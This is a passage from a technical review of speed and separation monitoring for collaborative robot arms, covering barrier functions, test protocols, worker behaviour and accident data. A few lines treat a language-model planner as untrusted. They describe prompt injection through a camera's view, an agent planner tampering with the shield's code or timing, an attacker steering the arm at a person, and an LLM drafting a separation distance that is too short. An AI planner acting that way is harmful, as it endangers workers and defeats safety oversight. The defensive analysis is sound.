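where γ is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), so a state that starts safe stays safe. From the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter typically chooses the one closest to what the planner wanted. The proof requires that such a command always exists, and the motors may be too weak to provide one if a person moves suddenly.

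In June 2026, Parma and colleagues built speed and separation monitoring into a barrier function for a UR10e arm. They define h as d_min − C, where d_min is the smallest predicted distance between the person and the robot during a worst-case stop, and C is a margin of 0.25 m. They assume the person's measured acceleration stays constant until the arm stops. With their γ of 9.65 per second, h may fall no faster than 0.97 m/s when it is 0.10 m, and no faster than 0.10 m/s when it is 0.01 m.

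They tried two ways of using the inequality. Method I follows the planned path as closely as the inequality allows, but can swerve a long way to avoid a person. Method II can also slow the robot along the path, and limits how far it may deviate. The industrial baseline never leaves the path, and sets the robot's speed as if the person were always approaching at 1.6 m/s.

| | Method I | Method II | Baseline |
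|---|---|---|---|
| Laps in 15,000 s (simulation) | 994 | 789 | 41 |
| Waypoints reached (simulation) | 63% | 93% | 100% |
| Average share of planned speed (simulation) | – | 81% | 15% |
| Mean path error (simulation) | 38 mm | 14 mm | – |
| Mean path error (real arm) | 23 mm | 11 mm | – |

The study's headline result is that Method II had a 63% lower mean path error than Method I in simulation. On the real arm, the reduction was 51%. Parma and colleagues attribute the improvement to the limit on deviation, but they list its width as 4.43 radians (254 degrees) for the first two joints and more for the others. Unless that is a misprint, the limit can hardly have restrained the arm, and the improvement probably came from Method II's ability to slow down and its penalty for leaving the path.

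Most of the extra laps come from a less cautious assumption about how people will move. When the arm approaches someone standing still 0.60 m away, the baseline allows only 0.13 m/s because the person might start walking. The barrier function allows up to 1 m/s because it predicts that the person will stay still. If the person then thrusts out a hand at 1.6 m/s, the arm would hit it after about 0.23 s while still moving at 0.79 m/s, given the study's own reaction time and deceleration. Parma and colleagues reply that the controller updates its prediction 500 times a second and that C compensates for the errors, but C is too small to prevent this collision.

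Their real test with live camera data shows a similar problem. At some moments h was negative while the arm was still moving towards the person. The arm was braking or starting to swerve, but h had fallen faster than the motors could respond. They suggest a larger C and conclude that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety". That claim is too strong, because h could not have become negative if the proof's assumptions had held.

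Swerving can also disrupt the task. Römer and colleagues compared their filter, which brakes along the planned path, with a different barrier-function filter that steers the arm away. In the block-sorting task, the arm succeeded in 80% of runs with braking and 43% with steering. Steering often pushed the arm into positions absent from the model's training data, and recovering was difficult.

### Testing the assumptions

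All these filters need data on where people are. The tests of SARA shield used a motion-tracking system, which is impractical in most factories. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with cameras and a trained model that predicts where 13 of the person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds. They surrounded each predicted joint with a sphere large enough to contain the true position in 99.99% of calibration cases. They then placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated arm 265 billion times and found four dangerous contacts.

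From this they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that the rate of dangerous failures is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is just inside the range for PL d, but it holds only for conditions like those in the test:

- The person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. A person who worked there for longer would probably push the rate above the PL d limit.
- The researchers removed all recordings in which a body part moved faster than 2 m/s, so the figure does not cover people who lunge or fall.
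- The method assumes that exactly one person is always present.
- The simulated arm repeated one recorded pick-and-place movement.

The fixed movement matters most when the planner is untrusted, because a wrong prediction causes harm only if the arm goes where the person really is, and a planner can send the arm near people more often than the recorded program did. The failure rate therefore doesn't hold for every planner, although the shield's theorem does. Thumm, Frei and colleagues call the figure "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d, which also requires a suitable architecture. Their system has a single channel, so it can't meet category 3 on its own.

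The filters also need a correct model of the robot. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, notes that reachability-based methods rely on a reasonably accurate model and adapt less well when the dynamics or obstacles change. The verified stop is valid only for the load and outline in that model, so the integrator must assume the worst load and the largest object within reach, as when calculating the separation distance.

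*ShieldVLA* (2026) avoids the need for an explicit model by training a second model to estimate which states are safe. It uses these estimates during training to steer a vision-language-action model back from danger. This may well make the planner safer, but the estimates can be wrong, so the method doesn't prove that the robot will stay safe when an attacker controls the planner.

Finally, the theorems cover the algorithm but not the computer that runs it. Parma and colleagues ran their solver in Python on a desktop processor. It failed to find a solution within its 2-millisecond cycle 0.0004% of the time, or about seven times an hour, and the controller then repeated its previous command. One repeated command will rarely hurt anyone, but PL d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, and nobody has shown that these lapses meet that limit. A reachable-set shield has a better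 fallback because it already has a verified stop ready, but it still needs a working computer to execute it. If the planner runs as an agent on the same machine, it could also slow the shield down or change its code.

### Comparison with a certified zone

A certified zone promises less than either filter, but it also assumes less.

| | Reachable-set shield | Barrier function of Parma and colleagues | Scanner field and software limit |
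|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | The arm is at rest before it touches anyone | The predicted distance stays above a margin | The robot stops if someone enters the field or the arm crosses the limit |
| Data on people | Position of each body part | Position, speed and acceleration of 18 points on the body | Whether something is in the field |
| People's movement | Any direction, up to a set speed | Constant acceleration during the stop | A set approach speed, built into the size of the field |
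| Computer | Usually has no safety rating | Has no safety rating | Safety-rated |

An assessor can test a scanner field by walking into it and measuring how far the arm travels before it stops. Testing a shield is much harder, because its response depends on the position of every part of the person's body and of the arm.

An integrator can combine the methods, but only some combinations keep the shield's advantage. A software limit around the table keeps it, since the limit restricts the arm whether or not people are near. A full-sized protective field would stop the robot long before a person came close enough for the shield to be useful. To let people work beside the arm, the integrator would have to rely on certified power and force limiting if the shield failed, or wait for a safety-rated version of the shield. Until such a version exists, the shield can reduce collisions and unnecessary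 stops, but the certified functions should be sufficient without it.

### A language model that drafts the safety condition

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help engineers write the safety condition at design time, rather than to control the robot. Fixed code on two small computers then applies that condition to camera images, so an instruction hidden in the camera's view can't rewrite it.

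The researchers prompt the model to act as a senior functional safety expert and interpret ISO 13849-1. A program extracts the key variables from its answer and inserts them into a condition for the distance d between person and robot:

d ≥ v_max·T_stop + 1.5·d_brake

Here v_max is the highest relative speed, d_brake is the robot's braking distance, and T_stop is the time from camera exposure to the safety decision. Despite its name, T_stop excludes the robot's braking time. The person keeps walking while the robot brakes, and only the extra half of the braking distance allows for that movement.

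The condition's distance is almost half a metre too short for a robot that moves at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² near a person walking at 1.6 m/s. With the study's longest measured T_stop, 58 milliseconds, the condition gives 0.60 m. With the same numbers, the standard separation formula gives 1.06 m before any allowance for an outstretched arm.

The procedure's automatic check would not find this error, because it tests only whether the fault-tolerance requirements are valid and accepts the condition if they are. The two computers would not find it either, because both apply the same formula. Separation distances are also covered by ISO 13855 and ISO 10218-2, not by ISO 13849-1.

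The remaining check is review by engineers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues describe the model's output as "subject to engineering verification" and do not claim certification, but they do not specify how to verify it. A reviewer could compare the condition with the standard formula term by term, then test whether the robot stops in time at its highest speed and heaviest load. One careful review can be enough for a condition that never changes. If staff ask the model for a new condition whenever the task changes, they need to repeat the review each time. Otherwise, an unchecked language model will set the safety distance.

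## Laboratory measurement: stopping, reaction and detection in practice

A separation distance is only as accurate as the times and speeds used to calculate it. An integrator can't just copy these from a data sheet, because they vary with the load, the pose of the arm and the position of the sensor. Researchers have measured reaction times, stopping distances and missed detections in laboratories, mostly with an arm that repeats a known movement.

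### Separating reaction from braking

If an arm stops 45 cm after someone breaks a light beam, we can't tell from that figure alone how far it travelled before the brakes engaged. Marvel and Norcross, the NIST researchers who questioned the formula's inputs, separated the distance travelled before braking from the distance travelled during braking by using a light beam and repeating runs at different speeds.

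This works because reaction and braking grow differently with speed. For an arm that brakes evenly, the distance D travelled after the signal is

D = v·T_r + v²/(2a)

and dividing by the speed gives

D/v = T_r + v/(2a)

If stopping distance divided by speed, D/v, is plotted against speed, the points fall on a straight line that meets the vertical axis at the reaction time. Suppose an arm takes 0.088 m to stop from 0.5 m/s, 0.238 m from 1.0 m/s and 0.451 m from 1.5 m/s. D/v is then 0.176, 0.238 and 0.301 s. Extending the line to zero speed, where no braking is needed, gives a reaction time of 0.113 s.

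Marvel and Norcross obtained a reaction time of 0.113 s for an arm mounted on a rail, with a further 0.019 s for 99.9% confidence, so a cautious integrator would use 0.132 s. If the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves at 1.5 m/s toward each other, they come 0.41 m closer in that time, before any braking. Escaida Navarro and colleagues assumed a reaction time of only 0.004 s in their calculation for the UR10e. The UR10e may well react faster than the arm on the rail, but if it also needed 0.132 s, the person's walking during the extra time would alone add 0.20 m to the calculated distance of 0.24 m.

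Late data have the same effect as a slow reaction. In Marvel and Norcross's example, an approach at 2 m/s covers 1 m during a half-second delay, so the controller calculates with a gap that is 1 m too large.

They also found that the robot's measured speed differed from its commanded speed, and that the tracking of a walking person was noisy. In the scanner cell that needs a 2.04 m field at 1.5 m/s, an arm that actually moved 10% faster would need another 13 cm. Position noise matters more once software converts it into a speed. If two readings 0.1 s apart are each wrong by 5 cm in opposite directions, the calculated speed is wrong by 1 m/s. This is a good reason to assume the standard walking speed unless the tracking is very good.

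The reaction time applies better than the other measurements to a cell with a language-model planner, because the planner is not part of the safety path.

### Scoring the severity of a failure

A pass/fail test does not distinguish a near miss from a direct hit. Marvel (2013), in *Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces*, proposed a finer measure that encloses the robot and the obstacle in bounding regions and, if these overlap, expresses the severity as a percentage of volume penetration. For two spheres of radius 0.5 m, the overlap is about 1.5% of each sphere when their centres are 0.9 m apart, and 31% when they are 0.5 m apart.

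The evaluation also covers sensor uncertainty and the effect on productivity. Without a productivity measure, an algorithm could get a perfect score by never letting the robot move. The overlap percentage alone doesn't account for the arm's speed, so a slow contact and a full-speed collision could get the same score.

### Test protocols for integrators

COVR, a European project on the safety of collaborative robots, published step-by-step tests that an integrator can run on a finished cell. Its *Maintain safe distance* test covers the robot arm. The tester places a wire encoder, which measures how far a wire has been pulled out, where a person would enter the workspace. The tester then attaches the wire's free end to the nearest part of the arm. While the robot runs its program, an actuator trips the sensor, and the encoder records how far the arm travels and how long it takes to stop. To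 the arm's travel, the tester adds the distance a person would walk in that time, the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person's position.

In the protocol's example, the sensor triggers when the person is 1.85 m from the reference point:

| Run | Time to standstill | Where the arm stops | Distance to allow for the person | Trigger point needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 s | 0.81 m | 1.03 m | 1.84 m | Pass |
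| 2 | 0.53 s | 0.80 m | 1.10 m | 1.90 m | Fail |
| 10 | 0.51 s | 0.82 m | 1.07 m | 1.89 m | Fail |

In run 2 the arm travelled a centimetre less before stopping than in run 1, but it took 0.04 s longer to stop. Measuring only the stopping distance would not have shown this extra time, in which a walking person covers 6 cm.

The tester has to trip the sensor at several points along the movement, because no one can know the worst point beforehand. COVR recommends starting with widely spaced points and adding more around the most critical section.

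The protocol requires a new validation after any change to the robot program. Taken literally, this would mean a new round of tests for every request in a cell with a planner. The protocol also requires testing at the robot's maximum speed if no safety function monitors the speed, which suggests testing the whole range of permitted motions instead of each new program. For a zone that does not adjust itself, COVR considers it enough to test with the highest expected payload and speed. With an untrusted planner, these are the highest that the cell permits. Because the wire measures movement along only one line, the integrator also has to repeat the test for different directions and poses.

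COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* (2021) covers sensors that monitor a volume. A camera points down at a floor marked with a grid of dots while the arm and a test dummy move towards each other. Once the arm has stopped, the tester counts the dots between them and corrects for their height above the floor. The remaining gap must be larger than the intrusion distance plus the position uncertainties, a total of 0.40 m in the worked example. The test is passed only if all ten repetitions pass.

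With the arm at 1.2 m/s and the dummy at 1.6 m/s, only six of the ten runs in the example passed. When both moved at 0.2 m/s, all ten passed. The arm and dummy did not collide in the four failed runs, where the smallest gap was 0.35 m. The arm stopped within the assumed 0.512 s in every run, so slow braking did not cause the failures. The protocol's explanations include slow scanning. According to the protocol, testers can also hardly reproduce the dummy's speed exactly.

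Ten passes out of ten are weak evidence, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in four. To show that fewer than one approach in a thousand fails, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Ten runs can reveal a badly placed sensor or a wrong braking time, but not a rare fault.

The US Robotic Industries Association has also been preparing a technical report on test methods for SSM distances. StandICT.eu's *RIA TR R15.1006-202X* lists the report as under development. It will offer non-binding guidance.

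### Hands that the sensor missed

In *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023) applied the COVR sensor test to a FANUC arm that can lift 25 kg. Their sensor was a prototype 3D laser scanner developed for railways. The arm carried a wooden cube at 0.2 m/s towards someone who was walking at 0.4 m/s, standing still or reaching out. The required gap was 20 cm.

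| Person's movement | Trials | Passed | Gap after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking towards the arm | 5 | 5 | 21.1–31.9 cm |
| Standing still | 3 | 2 | 19.9–24.4 cm |
| Reaching out with the hands | 4 | 2 | 17.2–21.5 cm |

The failed trial with a standing person fell short by 1 mm, and another trial passed by 1 mm. The method can't resolve such differences because the arm moved 8 mm between pictures. The camera took 24 pictures a second, but the protocol specifies at least 100.

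The two failures with outstretched hands are more serious. In one, the system did not detect the hands, and in the other it detected them too late. The scanner's resolution may explain these failures. At its fastest setting, it spreads 47 lines over 40 degrees, which puts them about 5 cm apart at a distance of 3 m and 12 cm apart at 8 m. COVR allows at most 5–6 cm for detecting an arm. Finer patterns take longer to scan. The finest takes 2.5 seconds, during which a person can walk 4 m.

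Podgorelec and colleagues allowed only 0.1 m for undetected intrusion, compared with the 0.85 m that ISO 13855 requires for a sensor that may miss an arm. Systems that track individual body parts often use a small allowance to save space, but it is adequate only if they actually detect the hands.

The gaps were also measured to the tool centre point, not to the surface of the 20 cm cube, because the model of the arm left out the load. Wherever the cube stuck out towards the person, the real gap was smaller than the table shows. The scanner was a prototype, so these trials don't give a miss rate for certified sensors. They support testing a sensor with outstretched hands and with the largest object the planner could have the arm pick up.

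The protocol's critical situations include harder cases, such as a person holding a stick too thin for the sensor to detect reliably, or turning so that their body hides an arm stretched towards the robot. COVR expects a single sensor at the side to fail the hidden-arm test unless the intrusion distance is very large. Podgorelec and colleagues recommend an overhead scanner or several scanners, and warn that a second person can suddenly appear from behind the first.

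### What the zones cost in time

Larger margins make the robot stop more often. Scalera, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration through online scaling*, compared three ways of setting the zones around a Franka arm with a reach of 0.855 m:

- **Static zones** assume that the arm always needs its worst-case stopping time of 0.40 s. They extended 1.58 m around each part of the arm in the simulations, so the arm could not move while anyone was in its workspace.
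- **Stepwise zones** depend on the arm's current motion. The controller tries up to ten preset stopping times and takes the first one the motors can achieve.
- **Optimised zones** use the shortest stopping time the controller can calculate without exceeding the motors' torque limits. In the simulations this averaged 0.104 s, and the zones extended about 0.3 m.

The team first ran 100 simulations per method, with a person walking around the arm at up to 1.6 m/s. They then ran one trial per method with a real arm and a depth camera. In *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*, Scalera, Lozer and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with 27 volunteers, who walked back and forth along a taped line without knowing which method was active.

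| Test | Optimised | Stepwise | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations (10 s without stops) | 12.1 s | 13.1 s | 29.2 s |
| One trial with a real arm (30 s without stops) | 37.8 s | 51.5 s | 96.3 s |
| 27 volunteers, change from static zones | −60.7% | −53.0% | – |

The advantage over static zones is consistent, at 59% in the simulations, 60.8% in the single trial and 60.7% with the volunteers. The advantage of optimised over stepwise zones varies much more, from 8% in the simulations to 26.5% in the single trial and 16.5% with the volunteers. The 16.5% figure is the most reliable for a real arm, because the 26.5% depends on how one person walked. In an earlier experiment, Scalera, Giusti and colleagues also found that dynamic zones significantly shortened a sorting task, so the advantage over static zones is not limited to arbitrary movements.

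These comparisons measure the size of the zones, the number of stops and the time lost, but not how often the arm came closer to a person than the formula allows. In the volunteer tests, the controller checked the distance 20 times a second, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 8 cm between checks. The results are good evidence that dynamic zones save time, but not that they are as safe in practice as static ones.

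Dynamic zones also depend more on what the planner does than static zones do. They save time by using a calculated stopping time instead of the worst case, and Scalera and colleagues' calculation assumes an accurate model of the arm's dynamics. If the planner has the arm pick up a heavy object that is missing from the model, the real stop may take longer. If it takes twice the average of 0.104 s, a walking person comes 17 cm closer during the extra time, which is more than half the radius of the zone. The static zones would still leave time to spare.

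Combining SSM with power and force limiting can also save time. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, integrators typically set one constant speed based on the worst possible collision at a workplace. This lengthens every cycle. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) compared separate and combined methods in a mock collaborative task with a KUKA LBR iiwa arm and a depth camera. The arm performed best when it ran at full speed until any part of the person crossed a distance threshold, then slowed to a speed at which contact is tolerable. It stopped completely only when the person's head came too close.

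This requires a sensor that can tell a head from a hand, and the floor scanner in the example cell can't. As with power and force limiting alone, the slower speed is safe only for the tool and workpiece that the integrator assessed.

Slowdowns also make it hard to predict how long a job will take. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) found that a simple neural network can estimate the slowdown from data on past runs. Such estimates can help a planner schedule tasks, but the safety controller should not use them.

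### Motions that nobody scripted

In nearly all these tests, the researchers knew the arm's movement in advance. Podgorelec and colleagues therefore loaded a copy of the robot program into the monitoring computer so that it could calculate where the arm would be one scan later. This prediction prevented a violation in one of the 12 trials. With a language-model planner, the computer would need a new copy of the program for every request, and its predictions would depend on data from an untrusted source.

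The simulations by Scalera and colleagues are a little closer to how an open-ended planner would move a robot, because the arm moved between random poses and at least one joint reached its top speed. But random movements seldom head straight for a person at the worst moment, as an attacker's might. The head-on approach in COVR's sensor test is better for testing that case. An integrator could repeat it from many poses, at the highest speed the safety controller permits and with the heaviest and longest objects within reach.

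Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, ran learned controllers under an active separation monitor. Two arms, one with a gripper and the other with a soldering iron, attached cables to electric motors in a factory without a fence. The controllers for inserting the cables and positioning the iron learned from human demonstrations, and the controller for grasping the motors learned from camera images recorded around the correct grasp position. A fixed schedule set the order of the steps. A neural network used 3D laser data to estimate which parts of the space around the arms were occupied. The arms stopped if more than 0.1% of the stop zone was occupied, and slowed to 70% speed if more than 0.1% of the outer zone was occupied.

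The team recorded the production of ten motors with workers present and replayed the data offline to compare how much different zones would slow production. The learned monitor added 9% to the production time, a dynamic zone based on the separation formula 11%, and a fixed margin of 0.2 m around the table 23%. Replacing the fixed margin with the dynamic zone would reduce total time by about 10%, far less than the 60% in the volunteer tests. The volunteers kept walking into the workspace, whereas the operator on the production line mainly had to load and unload parts every 12 to 15 minutes. The replay also assumes that the workers would have moved the same way whichever monitor was running.

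The arms kept moving while someone was in the outer zone, so Kim and colleagues also calculated how hard a collision could be. The maximum energy was 0.295 joules for one arm and 0.167 for the other, below the limit of 0.49 joules for a blunt impact on the hand. However, one arm holds a soldering iron, which is pointed and hot, and both arms reach at least eight times the 0.02-joule limit that SARA shield uses for an edge. Both also exceed the limit of 0.11 joules for the face. Kim and colleagues consider contact with the head unlikely because the tools work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, but a worker who bends down could bring their face to that height. Protecting the face as well would mean slowing the arms to about 43% of normal speed instead of 70%.

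The monitor is a research prototype without safety certification. Kim and colleagues trained the controllers to solder well and did not try to make them drive an arm at a worker, so the test is better evidence about ordinary operation than about an untrusted planner. Römer and colleagues tested SmolVLA, which is closer to a language-model planner, under a motion filter, but that filter had no safety rating either. None of these experiments measured how much space remains between the arm and a person when a language-model planner drives the arm towards them and a safety-rated monitor has to stop it.

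## Observation of working cells: how people and companies use the zones

People in the laboratory tests walked along taped lines or reached out on request, but workers take short cuts, fetch dropped parts and clear jams. Their employers decide whether to review the zones when the work changes. The evidence comes from behavioural studies, two production cells and accident records. None of it involves a language-model planner, but it shows the factory conditions in which one would operate.

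### Working beside an invisible zone

Workers can't see where the zone monitored by a 3D sensor begins. In a pilot study presented in 2012, DGUV's research institute examined how people behave beside such a zone, and DGUV still draws on the study in its 2026 guidance. Participants did an assembly task and a pattern-recognition task at a real turntable, while a virtual display showed a robot working next to them. This setup let the researchers track every movement without putting anyone at risk.

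Twenty people each completed 40 work cycles, half with a spherical detection zone and half with a box-shaped one. The researchers counted how often people entered the detection zone with no marking, with a marking on the floor, and with a warning zone outside the detection zone. In a real cell each entry would stop the robot, so the count measures lost production more directly than danger. It still matters for safety because DGUV regards unwanted stops as an incentive to tamper with the equipment.

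The number of times people entered the zone varied greatly from person to person. Cautious people kept extra distance from the boundary. Others looked for the most efficient route and were willing to enter the zone if it delayed them only slightly. DGUV does not report how many people were in each group.

The warning zone led to fewer entries than either of the other conditions. The floor marking mainly changed where people entered. They mostly clipped the edges of the box without the marking but entered more evenly across the front with it, which suggests that they could not judge from a line on the floor where the boundary was higher up. DGUV therefore recommends marking the zone at height where possible. It also calls floor markings combined with warning areas effective, although it does not list that combination among its test conditions.

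People entered the sphere less often than the box. The sphere had no corners sticking out into the walking path, but it was also smaller, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shape from that of size. For practical use, DGUV prefers an upright cylinder, which is easier to calculate than a sphere and takes up little additional space that people would need.

The measured movements also agreed with the standard speeds of 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for hands. This check is useful because those values are based partly on much older studies, mainly of people loading presses. It covers routine assembly, but not the running or falling that Marvel and Norcross worried about.

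Workers may accept an occasional stop because they know the robot's routine. If the arm is always at the far tray when a worker cuts across the corner of the zone, the stop seems like a formality. When a language model plans the robot's motion, the arm may be close by the next time. A correctly sized field still protects the worker because its size does not depend on anyone's habits, but that protection is lost if someone has shrunk the field to avoid nuisance stops.

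### Crawling under the zone

A 3D zone has to end above the floor, which leaves a gap, and the same institute tested whether people could get through it. After a preliminary study with ten adult employees, the researchers had 43 school pupils crawl under invisible detection zones set at different heights. The pupils were at least 14, the youngest age that ISO 13855 covers, so they were the worst case for body size.

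| Gap above the floor | Pupils who got through |
|---|---|
| 300 mm | 41 of 43 |
| 250 mm | 30 of 41 |
| 200 mm | 1 |

The depth of the zone mattered much less than the height of the gap. Pupils touched a zone 2 m deep more often and for longer than one 0.2 m deep, but contacts did not increase sharply beyond any particular depth. The adults could also squeeze sideways through gaps of about the same size between the zone and a wall.

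The pupils crawled at 0.1 to 0.4 m/s. In DGUV's worked example with the finest sensor, the edge of the zone is 973 mm from the hazard zone. A person crawling at 0.4 m/s would cover that distance in about 2.4 seconds, and the robot would keep running.

The test measured whether people can crawl under a zone, not how often they would. Few workers would do it to save time, but someone reaching for a part that has rolled under the table might go under the zone without noticing. Standing up would then trigger the stop, but the person might already be within the arm's reach.

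The gap matters more with a planner, because a planner might send the arm down to retrieve the same dropped part. A fixed program that packs trays keeps the arm at table height, well above someone on the floor. The integrator can keep a planner from sending the arm lower by setting the lower face of the software limit at table height.

### Two production cells

Bajrami and colleagues, of the Fraunhofer manufacturing institute in Stuttgart, observed two working cells at two companies. A depth camera in each cell recorded people's positions over several shifts, and software sorted the people into those working at the cell and those passing by. Workers spent most of their time in a compact area in front of the fixture, and people rarely entered large parts of the safety zone.

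The team used these records to choose the size of the protective field. A large field allows a fast robot but catches more passers-by, while a small one catches fewer but requires a slower robot or harder braking. The software replayed the recorded movements against several fields, all of which satisfied the separation formula, and picked the one with the lowest value of

c_s·λ + c_p·(1 − v/v_nom)

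Here λ is the rate of protective stops, c_s is the time lost per stop, v is the highest speed the field allows and v_nom is the robot's normal speed. The factor c_p converts lost speed into lost time.

Suppose a large field allows full speed but causes 12 stops an hour, each lasting 20 seconds. A smaller field causes only two such stops but limits the robot to 90% of its speed, which adds 90 seconds of lost time an hour. The cell loses 240 seconds an hour with the large field and 130 with the smaller one, so the smaller field is more productive.

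For one of the real cells, the method yielded a proposed protective distance of 1.435 m, down from 1.744 m. A shorter distance normally requires a lower permitted speed. With the reaction time, deceleration and reach from the earlier scanner-cell example, this reduction would lower the permitted speed from 1.14 to 0.72 m/s.

Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. This gain is well below the laboratory gains from dynamic zones. The difference is plausible because the method sets the field once instead of adjusting it continuously. Two cells are too few for a general estimate, and confidentiality agreements prevented the team from publishing all the data.

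The camera has no connection to the robot's controls. It produces a proposed field, which a safety engineer reviews and which takes effect only after the usual acceptance procedure. If the engineer checks the proposal against the separation formula, an error in the camera's data can make the field less productive but not unsafe. The companies would not have allowed the installation without these restrictions. A language model could propose zone settings under the same restrictions.

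### Why companies leave an accepted cell alone

Bajrami and colleagues could recruit only these two companies. Each attempt took considerable persuasion, partly because of concerns about data protection. Both companies were also reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance testing, because any change would require a new risk assessment.

Other companies seem to share this attitude. Bauernhansl, Huber and Kraus published a survey of German system integrators in 2025, and Bajrami and colleagues report its main results:

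- 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots.
- 43.8% of the implementation problems they reported related directly to the risk assessment, which they found slow and largely subjective.
- 66% expected safety-relevant data to help them with risk assessments.
- Only 32% thought it worthwhile to use such data to re-assess a cell that was already running.

The first figure reflects opinion about standards rather than measured loss of output. The last two are more informative because they show that many integrators who would welcome the data would still not reopen a finished assessment to use it.

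This reluctance can protect people, since a company that dislikes reopening an assessment is less likely to enlarge the robot's permitted space without good reason. But it may also lead the company to treat every new task as covered by the old assessment. A robot running a fixed program gets a new task only when someone reprograms it, while a planner could give it new tasks several times a day.

### What the accident records contain

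Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 robot-related deaths in the national register of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power came into contact with the worker. At least 24 of the workers died during maintenance. The type of maintenance is known for 17 of them, of whom 12 were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

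The true number of deaths is probably higher, because the register had no separate code for robots and Layne had to search short descriptions for words such as "robot". Only about a quarter of the descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or curtain, so the safeguards in most of the other cases are unknown. Calculating the risk per robot would also require the number of robots in use.

A few cases contain enough detail to ask whether a zone failed, whether someone bypassed it or whether there was none.

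| Case | What happened | Role of the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Car plant, 1979 | An arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept running. Colleagues found the worker 30 minutes later. | Apparently none that detected people |
| Die-casting cell, investigated in 1984 | A worker entered the cell with the power on, and the arm struck the worker. | Bypassed |
| Nebraska, 1999 report | Someone tripped a light sensor by accident, and a robotic platform crushed the operator. | A sensor signal led to the movement instead of preventing it |
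| Michigan, 2002 report | A moulding machine started its cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. | Nothing prevented the cycle from starting |

None of these accounts describes a safety controller failing, but they are too brief to rule it out. It is also unclear from them whether the machines in Nebraska and Michigan had any device for detecting a person. In the Nebraska case, as in OSHA's example of the cleaned reflector, a sensor signal set the robot moving.

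In the last three cases, the workers had not properly shut down the robot or locked out its power. Lockout means switching off the power and locking the switch so that nobody can turn it back on while a person is inside. Layne considers guarded cells combined with lockout during non-routine work the most effective protection against traditional industrial robots. Lockout also protects against an untrusted planner if the brakes hold the arm up, because no command can move a motor without power. A protective stop protects someone clearing a jam less well, since the planner's next movement can follow as soon as the stop ends.

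Newer official data cover injuries as well as deaths. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims. About 85% involved at most seven days off work, and one was for a death. Reviewers read each claim's description to determine whether the robot was caged and whether it had power.

| | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
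| Robot in a cage | 150 | 336 | 590 |
| Robot powered | 522 | 202 | 352 |

Uncaged robots appear in more than twice as many claims as caged ones. This does not show that uncaged robots are more dangerous, because the data do not include the number of robots of each kind and most descriptions don't mention whether the robot was caged. Speed and separation monitoring could not have prevented the injuries from unpowered robots. It would also have done little to prevent most of the 222 claims for overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, or the 114 for falls, slips and trips.

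The study classifies 76% of the claims as involving collaborative applications. The reviewers' examples of these applications include assembly, material handling and welding, which ordinary fenced robots also do. The data also begin in 2001, years before arms designed for fenceless work became common. We therefore can't use the figure to estimate how often people were injured in cells that used SSM or PFL.

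Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues reasonably suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. But they did not adjust the count for the number of robots or hours worked, and factory closures during the pandemic may have lowered the figure for 2020.

In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues analyze 77 severe injury cases reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. They call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual limbs, and for measures to reduce finger amputations after contact. A floor scanner like the one in the example cell detects legs and relies on distance to protect the hands. That works while the arm is moving and the person approaches from outside, but not if the robot restarts while someone's fingers are in the gripper.

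These records can't confirm or refute the calculated failure rates, because they rarely include which safety function was present or whether it worked. They are better evidence about when people get hurt, which is often during maintenance. A planner could make such work more frequent. Suppose a robot jammed once a week under its old program, and jams twice a day under a planner that handles unfamiliar objects. In a five-day week, someone then has to go to the robot ten times instead of once. Each visit is safe if the worker locks out the power, but the temptation to skip that step grows as the visits become routine.

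### When the planner invents a new task

The accepted assessment covers a particular robot application, including its workpieces and task program. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) lists this broader scope first among its main changes from the 2011 edition. A new program for a new object may therefore fall outside the assessment, even if the robot, scanner and software limits stay the same.

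ISO 10218-2 has no separate clause on changes after commissioning and deals with them mainly through the original risk assessment. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the integrator must now consider 22 kinds of task over the life of the cell, up from 10 in 2011, and the new list includes application changes and software integration. This requirement makes the integrator think about changes in advance, but it does not set a threshold for how different a task may be before someone has to reassess the cell.

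Stricter rules exist, such as COVR's requirement to repeat the validation after any program change, but nobody could follow them with a planner that writes 50 programs a day.

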